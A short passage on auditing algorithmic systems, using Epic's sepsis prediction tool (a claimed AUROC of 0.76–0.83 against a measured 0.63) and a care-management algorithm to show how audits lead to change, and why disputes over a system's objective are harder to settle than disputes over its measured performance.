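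Some audits have led to changes even though no law required them. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm worked with the researchers who had criticised it and tested a better label. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case involving Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. In 2017 Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it. A 2021 study measured an AUROC of 0.63, and after the study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

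The sepsis tool failed at its own objective, which made the case against it easy to state. Epic had published a performance figure, and researchers who measured the same thing got a lower one. An auditor who thinks a system has the wrong objective can't settle the matter by measuring performance, because the supplier can reply that the tool does what its customers bought it to do. The auditor then has to persuade the customers that they want something else.
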